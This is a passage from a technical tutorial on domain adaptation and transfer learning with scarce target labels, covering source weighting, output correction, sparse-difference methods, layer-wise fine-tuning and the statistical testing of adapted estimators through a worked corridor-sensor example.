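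Unlabelled data cannot improve these rates, since Kpotufe and Martinet proved that the limit holds even when both input distributions are known exactly, but it can show where labels are needed. Their method requests a label for a target observation only if fewer than k of its 2k nearest neighbours are already in the set chosen for labelling, and it repeats this check for a range of values of k. The set starts with all the source examples, so the method requests no labels where they are dense. It does not need the value of γ.

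### When two samples beat the better one

The results on transfer exponents describe the worst case over a wide range of distributions, including very irregular ones. For some distributions, using the source and target samples together can be better than using either alone by a factor that grows without limit.

This happens when each sample fills gaps in the other. Near x, the number of nearby examples is roughly proportional to np(x) + mq(x), and a method that adapts to the local amount of data has a squared error there of about

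(np(x) + mq(x))^(−r),  where r = 2β/(2β + d)

with β measuring the smoothness of the true function. The source alone does badly where p is small, and the target alone does badly where q is small. If these are different places, the combined sample avoids both weaknesses.

Under covariate shift with a bounded density ratio, the source has no such gaps. If q(x) is at most B times p(x) everywhere, then n source examples cover every part of the target at least as densely as n/B target examples would. They also cannot be much better than target examples overall. The target average of p(x)/q(x) is at most 1, so p is at most twice q on at least half of the target. On that half, the combined sample is no denser than 2n + m target examples. Apart from constants, the error therefore depends on n + m. Since n + m is at most twice the larger of n and m, combining the samples gains at most a constant factor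 over using the larger one alone.

Xiang, Zhou and Yang (2026), in *Synergistic Learning in Domain Adaptation with a Known Link*, work out when larger gains are possible, partly from results that Zhou and Yang had published in 2025. Rescale the readings to run from 0 to 1. Let the night readings be spread evenly, and let the density of the day readings be proportional to x^(a−1), so that a larger a means fewer low readings by day. The gain from combining the samples can grow without limit if a is greater than 2 + 1/(2β) and m lies well within the range

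n^((2β+1)/(2β+a)) to n

(At exactly a = 2 + 1/(2β), a much smaller gain is still possible.) With β = 1, a = 4 and 10,000 day examples, the range is 100 to 10,000 night examples. The table gives the resulting rates, again without constants.

| Night examples | Day examples alone | Night examples alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.215 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.046 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0046 |
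| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.0022 | 0.0022 |

Ten random night examples do not change the rate because too few of them fall in the gap. On average, only one lands in the lowest tenth of the range, where the 10,000 day readings also average one. The developer can do better by choosing which night observations to label, since 100 labels from the lowest tenth cover it as densely as 1,000 random ones would.

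Both transfer exponents based on nearby examples and earlier theories like them break down when readings have no upper limit. Zamolodtchikov covers that case with a *transfer function*,

T(k) = E_Q[p(x)^(−k)]

which measures how much of the target lies where the source is thin. T(k) can become infinite as k grows. Call the value of k at which this happens the source index, and define the target index in the same way with q in place of p. A sample's error then shrinks as its size to the power of minus its index, or minus r if r is smaller. Combining the samples improves on the better of these rates only if r lies between the two indices and the sample sizes fall within a certain range.

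For example, if both densities fall off exponentially, the source twice as fast as the target, then the source index is 1/2 and the target index is 1. In one dimension with β = 1, r is 2/3, which lies between them. For m between √n and n, the combined error is about (nm)^(−1/3). The rates are the same as in the table above, so 1,000 target examples again cut the error by about half. The estimator that achieves these rates requires r as an input, but not the indices.

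Xiang and colleagues also study cases where the two samples measure different but related quantities. If the source measures turning rate and the target measures heading, the target function is the integral of the source function. Combining the samples can then give an unlimited gain even with a bounded density ratio, because the source determines the curve's overall course well and the target adds local detail. With evenly spread inputs, however, an unlimited gain requires more target examples than source examples. If the source instead measures heading and the target measures turning rate, a bounded ratio again limits the gain to a constant factor.

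They tried both directions on recordings of a car's turning rate and a phone's GPS heading. For heading, the better sample alone gave 1.39 times the error of the two samples combined, with a 95% interval of 1.13 to 1.70. For turning rate, the combination was slightly worse than the better sample. Their preprint states the theorems without proofs.

### When the source favours the wrong label

If p(y|x) has changed, extra source data can pull the classifier toward the wrong answer in some places while helping in others. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, describe this with *local votes*. For labels +1 and −1, a distribution's local vote at x is its density there times the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1. With source weight u and plentiful data, a flexible classifier learns the sign of

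(1 − u) · (target vote) + u · (source vote)

Suppose the target vote is 0.2 and the source vote is −0.3. Their weighted sum is 0.2 − 0.5u, so the classifier gives the correct label, +1, only when u is below 0.4. In general, the label flips at u = 1/(1 + R), where R is the size of the opposing source vote divided by the size of the target vote. Pooling ten target examples with 10,000 source examples makes u equal to 0.999, so an opposing source vote just over a thousandth the size of the target vote flips the label.

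R varies by region but u is the same everywhere, so lowering u to keep a target label's influence in one region also reduces the source's contribution in regions where the source labels are right.

A source can do harm even when it doesn't change the labels that the best classifier assigns. Chen and Feng compare two sources, each mixed separately with the target at equal weight. The first source's vote has the same sign as the target's and is three times as large everywhere, so the combined vote is twice the target's. The second source's vote has the opposite sign and is half as large, so the combined vote is a quarter of the target's. If training reduces the excess risk on the mixture to 0.05, measured by the hinge loss that support vector machines use, the excess risk on the target is at most 0.025 with the first source and at most 0.20 with the second. If target data alone guarantee at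 most 0.10, adding the second source makes the guarantee worse, even though the best classifier for the mixture is also the best one for the target.

Chen and Feng also prove a limit on what such a source is worth when the boundary between the labels is a flat surface. They split the source's signal into a part of strength s, which points in the same direction as the target's, and a part of size at most τ at right angles to it. Apart from constants, the lowest excess error that any method can guarantee is

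1/(m + s²/(1/n + τ²))

for s of zero or more. At s = 1, this is the formula for the biased offset with τ in place of δ. With τ = 0.2, 10,000 source examples are worth about 25 target examples at s = 1 and about 6 at s = 0.5. The limit applies to every method because target boundaries in different directions are compatible with the same source distribution, and more source data cannot distinguish between them.

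Chen and Feng's *selector* comes close to this limit without knowing s or τ. It works as follows.

1. Use some of the target and source examples to estimate s, and choose a source weight from the estimate.
2. Train a support vector machine with that weight on further examples from both samples.
3. Train another one on separate target examples alone.
4. Use a fourth set of target examples to estimate the direction of the boundary. Accept the classifier from step 2 only if the estimate of s was clearly positive and the classifier agrees with this boundary everywhere except in a narrow band around it. Otherwise use the one from step 3.

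The target examples cannot determine the label inside the band, so the source data can be used to improve the classifier there. An accepted classifier is rarely wrong outside the band, and errors inside it add little excess error because the labels there are nearly random. However misleading the source is, the excess error is therefore at most a constant times log(n + m)/m, which is the rate for target data alone multiplied by a logarithm. Chen and Feng do not show that the check in step 4 can run efficiently.

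Their simulations used a simpler rule, which picks the weight by cross-validation on the target and uses the source only if doing so lowers the held-out loss by more than 0.01. They used 50 target and 1,000 source examples with a spiral boundary, which they rotated in the source. At 90 degrees, pooling was already worse than using target data alone. At 135 degrees, pooling made the same mistakes across training samples, while giving each dataset half of the total weight made the predictions unstable. The cross-validation rule ignored the source in all 100 runs at that angle. When source and target were identical and the source was large, the rule had a somewhat higher error than pooling.

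Some informative sources are useless to any weighting scheme. If somebody moves the lamp to the other end of the corridor, a bright reading means "far" instead of "near", and reversing every daytime label would give a good night classifier. Nonnegative weights can make the daytime labels count for less, but they can't turn "near" into "far". Chen and Feng prove that, for sources whose labels usually oppose the target's, the worst-case error of such weighting is exponentially larger than that of reversing the labels when m is at most half of n. The proof relies on the extremely rare event that every label in both samples is wrong for the target, so the size of the gap has little practical meaning, although the limitation on weighting is real.

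### What has to be assumed, and what ten labels can settle

All these results assume independent examples. Their other main assumptions differ, as do the unknown quantities that determine what the source is worth.

| Result | Main assumptions | Unknown in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-David's bound | Limited flexibility (finite V), any kind of shift | λ |
| Hanneke and Kpotufe | Finite V, one classifier that is best on both source and target | ρ and the noise in each sample |
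| Kpotufe and Martinet | Covariate shift, smoothly varying label probabilities, limits on how the target inputs are spread | γ, smoothness, noise |
| Zamolodtchikov | Covariate shift, smooth true function, densities that are nearly constant over short distances | Both indices, smoothness |
| Xiang and colleagues | One input dimension, known relation between the two functions | Smoothness and, for uneven sources, the exponent a, both of which the method needs |
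| Chen and Feng, limit and selector | Inputs spread evenly over the same ball, flat boundaries through its centre | s and τ |

The exponents and indices describe how densities behave in ever smaller neighbourhoods or ever further out, which a finite sample cannot determine without further assumptions. λ, δ and τ depend on how the labels differ between source and target, so learning them takes target labels, which the developer lacks. The formulas also leave out constants, so "10,000 source examples are worth 100" describes only how the worth grows with n. The actual number for a given camera could be several times larger or smaller.

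The methods that adapt to unknown quantities need more than a few labels. With 10,000 source examples, the logarithm in Chen and Feng's guarantee is about 10, so with ten target labels the guarantee is a constant times 1, and an error rate can't exceed 1. The selector would also have to divide those ten labels among its four steps.

Knowledge from outside the data can help the developer choose the weight. Suppose tests of the sensor show that its offset never changes by more than 0.3 m between day and night. The developer can then use the best weight for δ = 0.3, which gives the source a little over half of the total weight. With ten night measurements, the expected squared error is at most 0.047 for any δ within the limit, less than half of the 0.100 for the night measurements alone.

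## Ways to train on source and target examples together

A developer with plentiful source data and a few target labels must decide how much to let those labels change the source estimator. Ten labels can determine one or two parameters well, but a modern network has millions. A method that fits more parameters can correct for more kinds of shift, but it also fits more of the noise in the labels. The procedures below are ordered by how much they let the labels change the estimator, from least to most.

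### Correcting the estimator's output

The most restricted procedure keeps the source estimator f and adjusts only its answers.

1. Run f on the labelled target observations.
2. Fit a straight line, y ≈ a·f(x) + b, to the results by least squares.
3. On the target, use a·f(x) + b in place of f(x).

In case B, where the lamp has dimmed to half power, the daytime rule returns 5 + y/2, so the true position is twice the output minus 10. This correction can be calculated from two noise-free labels, one at 2 m from the lamp, where the rule returns 6, and one at 8 m, where it returns 9. The position rises by 6 while the output rises by 3, so the scale a is 2 and the offset b is 2 − 2 × 6 = −10. The corrected estimator is right along the whole corridor. Fitting only the offset, with a best value of −3.5, only reduces the typical error from 3.7 m to 1.0 m.

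Now suppose somebody paces out the distances, so that each label has a random error of 0.5 m. With m labels, label variance s² and average labelled position ȳ, the expected squared error of the corrected estimator is

s² · [1/m + E_Q[(y − ȳ)²] / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The sum in the denominator runs over the labelled positions, so labels far apart give a much better correction than labels close together. The last column below also uses the fact that the light reaches zero at the far end whatever the lamp's power. The correction then has the form 10 − c(10 − f(x)), where only c is unknown.

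| Night labels | Typical error, fitting a and b | Typical error, fitting c only |
|---|---|---|
| One, at 2 m | not determined | 0.46 m |
| Two, at 2 m and 3 m | 1.55 m | 0.34 m |
| Two, at 2 m and 8 m | 0.49 m | 0.44 m |
| Ten, five at 2 m and five at 8 m | 0.22 m | 0.20 m |

Weighting the day examples cannot solve this problem. Every noise-free day example satisfies y = 10 − x, so the daytime rule has zero loss on them however they are weighted. Adding night examples to the pool doesn't solve the problem either. At a reading of 4, the day labels are 6 m and the night labels are 2 m. If the day examples have a share u of the weight at that reading, a flexible program returns 6u + 2(1 − u), which is correct at night only when u is zero.

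In this corridor the day data are hardly needed, since two night labels alone would determine the line 10 − 2x. Output correction is more useful when f is complicated, because the shape of the function can then be learned from the source data, and the target labels are needed only to estimate two numbers.

A linear correction to the output of f fails when the change acts on the sensor and f is curved. In the curved corridor from earlier, f is y = (10 − x)²/10 by day. At night the lamp runs at half power, which halves every reading, so the correct estimate is f(2x). A linear correction fitted to the outputs at the two ends of the corridor is off by 1.7 m at 2.5 m from the lamp. Doubling the reading before it enters f gives the exact distance and requires estimating only one number.

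Output correction also suits estimators that a developer may not retrain. *Guided Uncertainty-Aware Robust Domain Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and Cai, 2026) applies it to clinical prediction models, for which regulators restrict retraining. The method, GUARD, adds a linear function of the patient's features to a rescaled version of the deployed model's output. It then blends the correction for the target hospital with corrections estimated from other hospitals or earlier years. GUARD gives more weight to blends that are close to the target's own correction and precisely estimated, so several sources can help jointly even if none resembles the target. On rheumatoid arthritis records, it recalibrated a model with a small number of labelled records per year. The recalibrated model stayed accurate for several years, while corrections from target data alone degraded sharply.

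### Learning a sparse or smooth difference

A linear estimator with a thousand features has a thousand coefficients, far too many to estimate from a few dozen target labels. If only a few coefficients differ between source and target, the labels need only determine those few. Sai Li, Tony Cai and Hongzhe Li used this idea to build *Trans-Lasso* in *Transfer Learning for High-dimensional Linear Regression* (2020). It uses the *Lasso*, which is linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero.

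1. Fit a Lasso to the pooled source examples.
2. Compute its errors on the target examples.
3. Fit a second Lasso to those errors, which gives a sparse difference.
4. Add the difference to the source coefficients.

The Lasso needs many more than s·log p labels to estimate s nonzero coefficients out of p. With 1,000 features, ten of them relevant, it needs many more than 69 labels. By the same reasoning, if the source and target models differ in one coefficient, estimating that difference needs many more than 7.

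A scratched lens that spoils three pixels produces a sparse difference between the source and target coefficients. If a dimmed lamp halves every pixel value, every coefficient has to double, even though one number describes the change. A developer should therefore find the description in which the change is simple and choose a method that uses it.

Trans-Lasso typically fails by borrowing from the wrong sources. In the original paper's simulations, a naive version that pooled every source did worse than a Lasso on the target data alone when few of the sources were informative. The full method averages estimates from several candidate sets of sources to reduce this risk. A related method, *AdaTrans* (2024), selects which features or which samples to transfer. *Transfer Learning in ℓ1 Regularized Regression* (2024) describes two others: the data-shared Lasso, which fits source and target in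 one step, and the Pretraining Lasso, which passes on both the source coefficients and the list of features that the source fit selected.

The difference can also be smooth instead of sparse. In *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Regression*, Cai and Pu (2024) assume the difference is close to a polynomial of known degree. Case B fits this assumption exactly, since the night rule minus the day rule is (10 − 2x) − (10 − x) = −x.

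One method combines a reliable but imprecise estimate with a precise one that may be slightly biased. It uses the precise estimate if it falls within the reliable one's error bars, and otherwise moves it to the nearest end of the bars. For example, if the reliable estimate is 3 ± 0.5 m, a precise estimate of 3.2 m is kept, while one of 3.9 m becomes 3.5 m. Because the result always stays within the error bars, a misleading source can do only limited harm.

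Using source data helps only while the part of the difference between source and target that no polynomial can match is smaller than about m^(−β/(2β+d)), where m is the number of target labels, β the smoothness of the target function and d the number of inputs. With β = 2 and one input, this limit falls from 0.40 at 10 labels to 0.16 at 100, ignoring constants. As in the earlier theory, an imperfect source can therefore help when target labels are few and stop helping as more are collected. In a test on wine quality, adding data on white wine improved predictions for red.

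### Training on a weighted pool

The methods so far fix the source estimator first and then adjust it. A weighted pool trains a new one on both datasets.

1. Set some target labels aside.
2. For several source weights u between 0 and 1, train an estimator on the weighted average of the target and source losses.
3. Keep the value with the lowest loss on the labels set aside, and include u = 0 among the candidates so that the source can drop out.

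This fits u along with every parameter of the estimator. It suits small conditional shifts, and also covariate shift if the source losses are weighted by density ratios. It fails in case B, and ten labels are usually too few to choose u reliably. A single u also treats all source examples alike, so several recent methods use finer-grained rules for what to take from the source data.

**Adaptive sample sharing.** *When to Transfer* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Petetin, 2025) presents a method that adds source examples in chunks when fitting a linear estimator. The method estimates each chunk's *transfer gain*, which is the error of the target-only fit minus the error of the pooled fit, and adds the chunk only if this gain exceeds a safety margin. In simulations with 50 coefficients, the method used source examples only when the source and target coefficient vectors were less than about 0.5 apart.

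The practical rule is less cautious than the theory. A formal guarantee at the 5% level requires a margin of about 4.4 standard deviations of the estimated gain, but the experiments used 0.01. The method needs about 50 target examples for validation. On two real datasets it did about as well as training on target data alone, and Cherkaoui and colleagues conclude that its main benefit there is avoiding large losses.

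**Residual importance weighting.** Trans-Lasso largely accepts or rejects a source as a whole. Zhao, Zheng and Leng (2026), in *Residual Importance Weighted Transfer Learning for High-dimensional Linear Regression*, weight each source example separately. They first fit preliminary rules to source and target. The weight of a source example is then

(density of its error under the target rule) / (density of its error under the source rule)

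Errors are single numbers, so their densities are much easier to estimate than densities of a thousand features. The method drops examples for which the two rules differ too much, since their weights could become extreme. In case B the rules differ by exactly x metres at a reading of x. If the program keeps only examples where they differ by at most 0.5 m, it is left with those from the last half metre of the corridor, which are about 1% of the day data and the only day examples that are nearly right at night.

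Zhao and colleagues predicted the activity of one gene in nine brain tissues from 1,089 other measurements, also using data from 31 other tissues with 12,386 samples in total. Compared with a Lasso trained on the target tissue alone, Trans-Lasso reduced the prediction error by 29.8% on average, and the two versions of the new method reduced it by 38.7% and 43.4%.

**Conditional quantile matching.** Zhang, Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning Through Conditional Quantile Matching*, relabel the source examples instead of weighting them.

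1. For each source, train a generator that draws plausible values of y for a given x.
2. Draw many values from each generator at the labelled target observations.
3. Find one constant, and one multiplier per source, that make the combined draws match the target labels as closely as possible in distribution.
4. Relabel the source observations with this combination, and train on them together with the target examples. Density-ratio weights are optional.

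With one source, step 3 fits an intercept and a slope, so the method is a form of output correction. In case B it would relabel a day reading of 4 from 6 m to 2 m. Readings above 5 would get negative positions, but their density ratio is zero because they never occur at night.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method by predicting an app's monthly users by country, with four other apps as sources and about 200 observations per app. On one device platform, the mean squared error fell from 5.7 to 4.2 for a neural network and from 21.8 to 4.1 for kernel ridge regression. If the target's average response is not close to any combination of the sources' averages, a bias remains no matter how much source data there is. The curved corridor has this problem because f(2x) is not a multiple of f(x) plus a constant. The simulation by Zhang and colleagues does not, because the target's mean function is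 exactly a third of one source's mean function plus a constant.

None of these tests shows how well the methods work with ten labels. Cherkaoui and colleagues used at least 100 target examples, Zhao and colleagues chose tissues with more than 150 measurements, and Zhang and colleagues simulated 50 to 250.

### Retraining the last layer

A neural network computes *features* of its input in a series of layers. The last layer, the *head*, combines these features linearly into an answer. Output correction amounts to fitting a new head on a single feature, f(x). For a two-class problem, the head of the widely used ResNet-50 network has about 2,000 weights per class, while the whole network has about 25 million parameters.

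Retraining the last layer can work surprisingly well when the network has learned to rely on the wrong features from the source data. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) studies datasets with a misleading cue. In Waterbirds, 95% of the training images show waterbirds against water or landbirds against land, so the network learns to rely partly on the background instead of the bird. The paper's procedure has three steps.

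1. Train the network on the source in the usual way.
2. Collect a small labelled set in which every combination of label and cue is equally common, and compute the network's features for it.
3. Discard the head and fit a new one to these features by logistic regression, with a penalty that removes irrelevant features.

The next table gives the network's accuracy on the combination where it did worst, and its overall accuracy with each combination weighted by how common it was in training.

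| Dataset and misleading cue | Worst combination, before → after | Overall, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA hair colour, gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI sentence pairs, negation | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments toxicity, groups mentioned | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The method works because the network had also learned the useful features. It had learned them even when the background matched the bird in every training image. Its worst accuracy in that case was 38.4%, but this rose to 94% when the experimenters replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

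Retraining the head cannot recover information that the features don't contain. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the head of an ImageNet network on a mixture of ordinary and artificially restyled images. This raised the network's accuracy on corrupted photographs only from 39.8% to 40.7%, while training a whole network on the same mixture gave 45.7%.

Later work looked for the missing information in earlier layers. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can discard key attributes before its last layer. They fitted the new classifier to selected features from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Two studies of vision transformers, the design behind many current pretrained models, also support using earlier layers. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026)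 found that the final layers suffer most under distribution shift. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), final-layer features remained strong on datasets close to the pretraining data, but intermediate ones became increasingly useful on images with altered contrast or speckle noise. Both studies infer the size of the shift from fine-tuning results instead of measuring it. Still, their results give a developer who retrains only a head good reason to also try attaching it to an earlier layer.

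### Fitting the last layer first, then the whole network

*Fine-tuning* continues training a pretrained network on new labels and lets every layer change. This can make the network worse on inputs that the new labels do not cover. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains why, and a two-input example shows the mechanism.

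Suppose the true rule is y = 2(x₁ + x₂) and the pretrained feature is x₁ + x₂, which is what the task needs. The head multiplies this feature by a number that starts at zero. In all the labelled examples, x₂ is 0. Fitting only the head sets that number to 2, which makes the estimator correct for every input. If the feature can change too, gradient descent in small steps raises both the head and the feature's weight on x₁ until their product is 2, which fits the labels. The head ends at 1.25, and the weight on x₁ rises from 1 to 1.60. The weight on x₂ stays at 1, since no example involves x₂. The estimator is then 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which fits every label perfectly but is wrong whenever x₂ is not 0.

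This happens because the head starts from a bad value. The remedy is to fit the head first, with the other layers frozen, and then fine-tune all the layers from there. In the example, the head is already correct after the first stage, so the second stage changes nothing.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on ten shifts. They trained on one distribution, then tested on both that distribution and a different one, as if a developer had labelled night images from one part of a city and used the estimator in another.

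| Test data | Fine-tune everything | Head only | Head first, then everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution, average of six datasets | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Shifted, average of ten test sets | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| Trained on sketches, tested on photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on new photographs gathered the same way | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |

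Stopping the fine-tuning early did not solve the problem. Even with the stopping point chosen on the shifted test data, fine-tuning the whole model averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training only the head. Fine-tuning the whole model was better when the shift was very small, as in the last row, or when the pretrained features were poor.

These experiments used at least 20,000 labelled examples, so they don't show how well the method works with ten. The method also depends on good features in the last layer, and the 2026 results on vision transformers cast doubt on whether the features are good enough under large shifts. Those studies tested only the features, not the two-stage procedure.

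### Tuning selected layers

If a change affects only one stage of a network's processing, retraining the layers that perform that stage may be enough. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) divided networks into a few blocks, fine-tuned one block at a time with the others frozen, and compared the results.

The best block to tune depended on the shift. It was the first block for corrupted images, a middle block for classes with new subtypes, and the last layer for changed labels or misleading cues. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, tuning the first block beat tuning the whole network by almost 3 points on average. Tuning the first block helped even with one labelled image per class, but its advantage shrank with more labels. In the curved corridor, the dimmed lamp halves the reading. A first layer can double it again and the rest of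 the estimator remains correct, which is why early layers are the right place for such a repair.

Lee and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions from the web. The tissue slides in the table come from hospitals whose images differ in lighting, and the satellite images come from regions where buildings differ in shape and spacing.

| Layers tuned | Tissue slides | Satellite images |
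|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| Input embedding only | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 39.8% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Last layer | 90.1% | 36.9% |
| All | 92.3% | 38.9% |

The experiments used more labels than those in the training sets, because they also used held-out target examples to choose the learning rate and decide when to stop training. A developer also has to choose which block of layers to tune. Lee and colleagues tried choosing it automatically from the size of the gradients, which worked better than tuning the whole network but did not beat the best block chosen by hand.

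Later work gives reasons for caution about such automatic choices. In *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026), a diagnostic's choice of three out of seven layer groups ranked 11th among the 35 possible choices, no better than chance. But that experiment apparently corrected errors on an ordinary test set instead of adapting to a shift, and the choices differed by only a fraction of a percentage point. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) applies the idea to robot models that turn images and instructions into movements. It adds small trainable modules of different sizes to different regions of the network and freezes the rest.

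Tuning only the normalisation layers, which rescale features between the other layers, leaves even fewer numbers to fit. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) found that the result depends on how well the labelled examples represent the target. It measures this by comparing how far the labelled examples and the whole target each lie from the source. For a model trained on daytime photographs and used at night, ten photographs taken at dusk would represent the target poorly, because they are closer to the source than most night photographs are.

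### Fine-tuning everything

The most flexible procedure starts with the source network and trains all its parameters (86 million in a mid-sized vision transformer) on labeled target examples at a low learning rate, until the loss on held-out target examples stops falling. This suits large changes that affect many stages of the processing, if the developer has enough labels to cover the conditions of use. With few labels, the network fits their noise and loses useful parts of what it learned from the source.

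*How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) reports a case where restricted tuning was not enough to adapt networks that approximate physics simulations. Tuning only the normalisation layers and the head, 0.05% of the weights, was never better than training a new network from scratch and was worse in three of four comparisons. In one comparison, full fine-tuning gave an error of 0.0387, while freezing the network and adding 5% more parameters gave 0.0412. This does not contradict Lee and colleagues, because a change in the physics alters more than the appearance of the input.

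### What unlabelled target data add

A developer can use unlabelled target observations without retraining a network. Many networks contain *batch normalisation* layers, which subtract a stored mean from each feature and divide the result by a stored standard deviation. Both values come from source examples, and the developer can re-estimate them from the target observations.

In case B this repairs the estimator completely. Day readings have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2.08, and both halve at night. A night reading of 4 is 0.48 standard deviations above the night mean. The corresponding day reading is 8, and the daytime rule correctly returns 2 m for it.

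In case A, where the robot works at the other end under the full lamp, the same procedure introduces errors into a perfect estimator. The night mean is 3 and the standard deviation is unchanged, so re-estimation adds 4 to every reading and makes every position estimate wrong by 4 m. The method assumes that the sensor has changed but the distribution of the robot's positions has not. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* found that re-estimating these statistics helps with only a narrow set of shifts and sometimes reduces accuracy.

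Training on unlabelled data can fail more severely. Lee and colleagues tested a method that adjusts a network to make its average prediction over altered copies of an image more confident. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the unadapted network was right 46.5% of the time. Accuracy fell to 1.8% when the method adjusted all layers and kept the changes from image to image, but rose to 49.0% when it adjusted only the first block.

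*Semi-supervised domain adaptation* combines unlabelled target data with a few labels. Ha and Chen (2025) analysed it in *When few labeled target data suffice* for linear models in which y produces x, as a place produces an image. If x produced y instead, unlabelled data would provide information only about p(x) and could not help in this way. They proved that, for three kinds of change, the number of target labels required grows with the number of dimensions in which the mechanism changes, not the number of features. A dimmed lamp changes the mechanism in only one dimension, even if the sensor is a camera with a million pixels.

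When the kind of change is unknown, Ha and Chen prepare several estimators, each suited to a different kind, fine-tune them on the target labels, and choose among them with a small validation set. The number of validation examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. In the corridor, the candidates could be the daytime rule with its original statistics and the same rule with re-estimated ones, and one tape measurement would be enough to choose between them.

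### Choosing a procedure

The table suggests a starting point for each kind of shift. Its column boundaries are rough, because the number of labels needed depends on how noisy they are and how large the shift is. Whichever entry the developer uses, they should compare the resulting estimator with the unchanged source estimator on target labels not used for fitting.

| Kind of shift | Up to about 10 labels | Tens to hundreds | Thousands |
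|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Keep the source estimator, or weight by density ratio if the model is misspecified | Weighted pool | Weighted pool, or head first and then everything |
| Label shift | Weight source examples by how common their y is on the target | The same, or retrain the head | Head first, then everything |
| Sensor change that one or two numbers describe | Correct the input or output | The same, checking for curvature in the remaining errors | Tune the first layers |
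| Changed effect of a few features | Correct the output, as a stopgap | Sparse difference, or residual importance weighting | Sparse difference, or target data alone |
| Changed image appearance, such as noise or lighting | Re-estimate normalisation statistics and use the labels to check the result | Tune the first block | Tune the first block or everything |
| Misleading cue in the source | Label more examples where the cue is absent or reversed | Retrain the head on a balanced set | Head first, then everything |
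| Relation between x and y changed throughout | Use a simple model of the target data, and rely on other sensors | Compare several corrections, including target data alone | Fine-tune everything |

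## Testing an adapted estimator and monitoring it in use

A label used to fit an estimator cannot also give an unbiased test of it, because the fit has already adjusted to that label, including its noise. Labels used to choose among finished estimators have a similar problem. Suppose a developer tests ten adapted classifiers on the same ten labelled night images, and each classifier has a true error rate of 30%. If their mistakes are independent, the best scorer will make about one mistake on average, so its error rate will appear to be about 10%. An unbiased estimate of its true error rate requires labels that were not used for fitting or selection.

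### What a small test establishes

For a position estimator, the developer first has to decide what counts as a failure, such as an error of more than 2 m. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in k independent cases is (1 − p)^k. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k) ≈ 3/k

| Independent test cases | Upper limit after no failures | Upper limit after one failure |
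|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

An estimator's failure rate has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. An estimator with a true failure rate of 1% gets through 300 cases without a failure only 5% of the time, while one with a rate of 0.1% does so 74% of the time.

Images from the same walk are not independent, so a standard correction divides the number of images by 1 + (b − 1)c, where b is the number of images per walk and c is the correlation between failures on the same walk. If c is 0.2, then 300 images from ten walks are equivalent to about 44 independent images. A test with no failures then supports an upper limit of 7% on the failure rate, rather than the 1% that 300 independent images would support.

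### Dividing twenty labels

In case B, where the lamp is dimmed, suppose somebody has paced out twenty night positions to within 0.5 m. We use some of these labels, half of them at 2 m and half at 8 m, to fit a scale and an offset for the daytime rule, and the rest, at random positions, to test the adapted rule.

| Labels for fitting | Labels for testing | Typical error after correction | Upper limit on failures after a clean test |
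|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.35 m | 17% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.22 m | 26% |
| 16 | 4 | 0.17 m | 53% |
| 20 | 0 | 0.16 m | none |

Moving twelve labels from testing to fitting reduces the estimator's error by 18 cm but makes the test nearly useless. When there are only one or two numbers to fit, most of the labels should therefore go to the test. After the test, the developer can refit on all twenty labels. The refitted version is probably a little better, but it is untested, so the developer should check on unlabelled readings that the two versions give nearly the same answers.

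*Cross-validation* uses every label for both fitting and testing. The developer splits the twenty labels into five groups of four, fits on sixteen, tests on the other four, and repeats this until every group has been the test set. The twenty results estimate how well the fitting procedure does with sixteen labels. Because the five fits share most of their labels, the results are not independent, and the limits in the first table don't strictly apply. All labels from one walk should go into the same group, or the test set will contain near-copies of the fitting data. If the developer uses cross-validation to choose among procedures, the chosen procedure's score is too good, as with the ten classifiers.

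### Which estimators to compare

Every test should run the unadapted estimator, the adapted estimator, and one trained only on the target labels, under both the old and the new conditions. The next table gives their typical errors for case B with ten paced labels.

| Estimator | Night, lamp at half power | Day, lamp at full power |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted daytime rule | 3.7 m | 0 m |
| Straight line fitted to the night labels alone | 0.22 m | 7.3 m |
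| Daytime rule with corrected scale and offset | 0.22 m | 7.3 m |

The night column shows that adaptation worked but the source data contributed nothing. Somebody has to switch the correction off when the lamp returns to full power, as the day column shows. Testing only on night data would not have revealed this need or the reason for keeping the old rule.

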